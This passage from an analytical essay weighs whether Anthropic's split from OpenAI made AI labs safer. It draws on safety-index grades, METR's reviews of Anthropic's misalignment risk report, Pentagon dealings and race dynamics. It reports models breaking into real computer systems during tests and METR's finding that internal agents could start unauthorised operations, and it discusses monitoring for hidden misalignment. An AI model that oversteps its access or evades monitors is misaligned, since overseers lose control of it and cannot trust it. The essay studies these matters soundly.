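| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, or about one step on the letter scale. The nine companies' scores span 2.33 points, with the French company Mistral last, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about a sixth of the range. Google DeepMind, which was not founded by people who left another lab over safety, is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI. xAI scores 0.65, although its founder, Elon Musk, also co-founded OpenAI.

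The gap is widest in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. This fits a founder effect, because Anthropic's founders chose its legal structure. But both labs get a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is the area closest to the founders' stated reasons for leaving. The experts graded against absolute standards, so two labs could make unequal efforts and both fall far short of what the danger requires.

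Part of the 0.38 difference may also come from how open the companies are. The experts relied mainly on public information, so a company that publishes more gives them more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture, where sorting should matter most. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the experts disagreed by more than 0.38.

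The gap has also changed between editions. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and every other company got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the online discussion *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+. The gap went from at least two grade steps to none, then to one. SaferAI, a research non-profit, also ranks companies' safety frameworks, but the institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two would add little support.

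### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers with access to private documents can check more than a panel reading public ones. In October 2026, three researchers at METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine its Hugging Face break-in, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

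In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

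Low risk due to limited capabilities is weak evidence of a lab's commitment to safety, since a careless lab with equally limited models would pose a similarly low risk. Limited capabilities also offer less reassurance with each new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

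Anthropic does seem unusually willing to give outsiders access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October it began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact private information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

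Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but METR's criticisms of Anthropic's report suggest that those ties haven't made it uncritical.

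None of this shows whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, because METR hasn't published comparable reviews of the two. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR wrote that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing.

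The labs' worst known incidents look alike. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems during tests, and both paused some evaluations (Huamani). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration that connected its models to the internet while they were told they were in a simulation. Anthropic, the safety-minded lab, found three incidents in its first search and discovered a fourth that it had missed while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing similar or worse.

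### Why a gap doesn't prove that sorting caused it

The closest to a like-for-like test came when Anthropic and OpenAI both dealt with the Pentagon at about the same time. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2026, OpenAI was making its own deal with the Pentagon while some of its employees objected.

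Anthropic's staff may have influenced its original refusal. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which is rare evidence of a link between who works at a lab and what the lab does. However, the refusal could also reflect Dario Amodei's own views, or the damage that backing down would do to a company known for caution. The institute's experts still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

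Amodei was one of the people who left OpenAI, so his influence is part of the effect of the split. But his views are a rival explanation if the question is whether concentrating committed employees in one company changes its conduct, because he might have refused even without those employees.

Customers and laws complicate the comparison. A lab whose customers worry about reliability may test more carefully for commercial reasons, which would widen the gap even if its staff were no more committed to safety than the other lab's. State laws in California, New York and Illinois place similar duties on both labs, which could hide a difference by forcing the less careful lab to do what the other would have done voluntarily.

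There are also too few labs to rule out chance. Only one of the nine clearly split off over safety, and it would have a one-in-nine chance of ranking first even if a lab's origins had no effect on its grade. Repeating the index every six months doesn't solve this, because the institute keeps grading mostly the same companies.

Copying creates a deeper problem, because the split may have changed OpenAI as well as creating Anthropic. If an undivided OpenAI would have scored 1.8 today, the split helped, since both labs now score higher than that. If it would have scored 3.0, the split made both labs worse. The gap between the two labs is 0.38 in either case, so it can't show whether the split helped.

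A convincing test would therefore need measurements from before the split, but the index began almost four years after Amodei left OpenAI and after most of the 2024 safety departures. The test would also need other new labs for comparison, since young companies may behave differently from old ones regardless of why they were founded. Start-ups founded by people from Google DeepMind would be useful because their founders reported no dispute over safety. Even in a ranking of ten labs, two founded over safety would take the top two places by chance one time in 45.

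The same auditors would then have to ask every lab the same questions, with equal access and at similar levels of model capability. They should measure what labs do under pressure, such as how long a lab delays a release after a model fails a test. A single lab could run a smaller experiment on the effect of staff alone. It could randomly assign release reviews to panels with more or fewer signers of the July petition on pacing AI, hide the models' names, and compare the panels' decisions.

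### Does a cautious offshoot speed up the race?

A lab founded by people worried about AI still adds to the number of labs building it. Suppose two labs are each equally likely to finish a dangerous model at any time in the next 12 months. On average, the first model will be finished after four months. Adding a third such lab shortens that average to three months, even though nobody is working faster.

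Caution at the new lab only partly makes up for this. If it waits two months before releasing a finished model, the first release from any lab comes after about 3.5 months on average. If the other two labs also wait two months, the average rises to five months, which is later than with two labs and no waiting. In this example, adding the new lab delays the first release only if every lab waits more than a month.

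The example exaggerates the harm because the new lab's staff no longer speed up the old one, but it may also understate the harm because two companies can raise more money than one and may work harder when they compete.

There is good evidence that Anthropic itself moves fast. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company is developing AI systems twice as quickly as last year, even though Amodei has called for a slowdown. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed actions by Anthropic that seem hard to reconcile with caution, including designing its own chips, signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, and commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list along with Amodei's reply.

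It is harder to show that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Jacob Coxon's complaint that both OpenAI and Anthropic put beating their rivals ahead of safety supports the argument, but we can't infer from one person's impression how fast OpenAI would have moved if Google had been its only serious rival.

Amodei replied that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. He listed actions he says cost the company commercially, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, adding strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic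 to take several of them. Amodei also conceded that some of the actions on Calvin's list were mistakes.

Anthropic has shown that it is willing to make sacrifices, but the race-to-the-top argument also depends on other labs following its lead. Four practices appeared at both Anthropic and its competitors within a few years.

| Practice | At Anthropic | At other labs | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
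| Publishing a safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done so by June 2026 | International pledges in 2024, US and EU legal deadlines |
| Letting METR review misalignment risk | October 2025 | Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's exercise from February 2026 | METR's own efforts |
| Supporting state safety laws | SB 53 in California | OpenAI backed bills in Illinois and California | Pressure from staff, political backlash |
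| Weakening promises to pause | February 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also done so by June 2026 | Competition between all of them |

The spread of outside review is a fairly good example of how the sorting might have changed the labs' behavior. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's independent review alongside their own findings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and within four months METR was also working with three of Anthropic's rivals. This timing fits the idea that Anthropic made the practice easier for others to accept. But METR might have persuaded the rivals anyway, and nobody at those companies has said that Anthropic's example mattered.

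Safety frameworks spread more widely, but many are weak. The Future of Life Institute finds that some lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Governments also helped spread the frameworks. Anthropic may still deserve some credit for that, because a regulator can more easily require what a leading company already does.

The last practice in the table shows that labs can also lower their standards together. Some companies cited their competitors when they weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a slowdown, but only if their competitors, including those in China, stop at the same time.

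The labs have therefore copied each other's disclosures more readily than any commitment to wait. This matters for the added-competitor argument because, in the three-lab example, only waiting delayed the first release. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was under pressure from many sources at the time. On present evidence, Anthropic has probably helped make the industry more open, but there is much less reason to think it has slowed the industry down.

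### Can selection work with so few labs?

Anthropic is the only lab that clearly split off over safety, and Safe Superintelligence may be a second. Neither is reported to have closed, so selection has almost no foundings or closures to act on.

Luck would mostly decide whether caution spread, even if labs reproduced and died regularly. In a simple model, one of nine labs starts out cautious. Whenever a lab founds a copy of itself, another closes at random, and a cautious lab is 10% more likely than an incautious one to found the next copy. Caution eventually takes over the industry about 16% of the time, compared with 11% if it had no effect. If caution made a lab 10% less likely to found a copy, it would still take over about 7% of the time. With one cautious lab among 1,000, the same advantage would raise the chance from 0.1% to 9%, and the same disadvantage would cut it to almost nothing.

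Labs' growth provides more data than their births and deaths, but it is noisy. Suppose caution adds ten percentage points to a lab's annual growth, and other factors make growth vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. A study would need about 390 cautious labs and 390 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Investors and customers may be rewarding Anthropic for how well its models write code rather than for its caution. If so, its safety commitment spreads along with its sales, much as Y chromosomes spread in the simulated villages because the groups carrying them happened to grow. The commitment would then depend on Anthropic staying ahead in coding. A government can also reward a lack of caution, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic lost its contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models.

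A growing lab can reduce the trait's overall share if it grows by hiring people who lack it. In the earlier example of dilution, a lab grew from 940 staff to 5,300, and its committed share fell from 80% to 39%. Suppose its rival grows from 4,000 to 10,000 and stays at 20%. The first lab grows more than twice as fast in proportion to its size. In Price's terms, that faster growth adds about nine percentage points to the committed share of the two labs' combined staff, but the dilution inside the first lab subtracts about 14, so the combined share falls from 31% to 27%.

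Labs can copy each other's practices, so a practice can spread without any lab closing. But copying also makes the labs more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. If Amodei's race to the top succeeded completely, OpenAI would behave just like Anthropic, and it would no longer matter for safety which of them grew. Amodei can therefore be right that labs can change each other's norms, even if selection among labs never has much effect.

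Much of multilevel selection theory applies even when no groups are born or die. As Marín explains, it includes cases where an individual's success depends on the make-up of their group, an idea that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1945. That describes AI labs quite well. A safety researcher with many like-minded colleagues may win more arguments, get more computing power and stay longer than an equally committed researcher who is alone, whether or not their companies compete. Researchers could test this using thousands of careers, although they would still have only a few companies to compare.

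Researchers could get more groups to compare by studying teams inside the labs. Of the 280 supporting studies in Marín, 180 were laboratory experiments, in which scientists can set up as many groups as they need. Nobody can do that with AI companies, but large labs often form, merge and disband teams. OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024. If its safety teams disappear faster than its other teams of similar size and age, that would be a sign of selection against them, though members who move to other teams take their views along.
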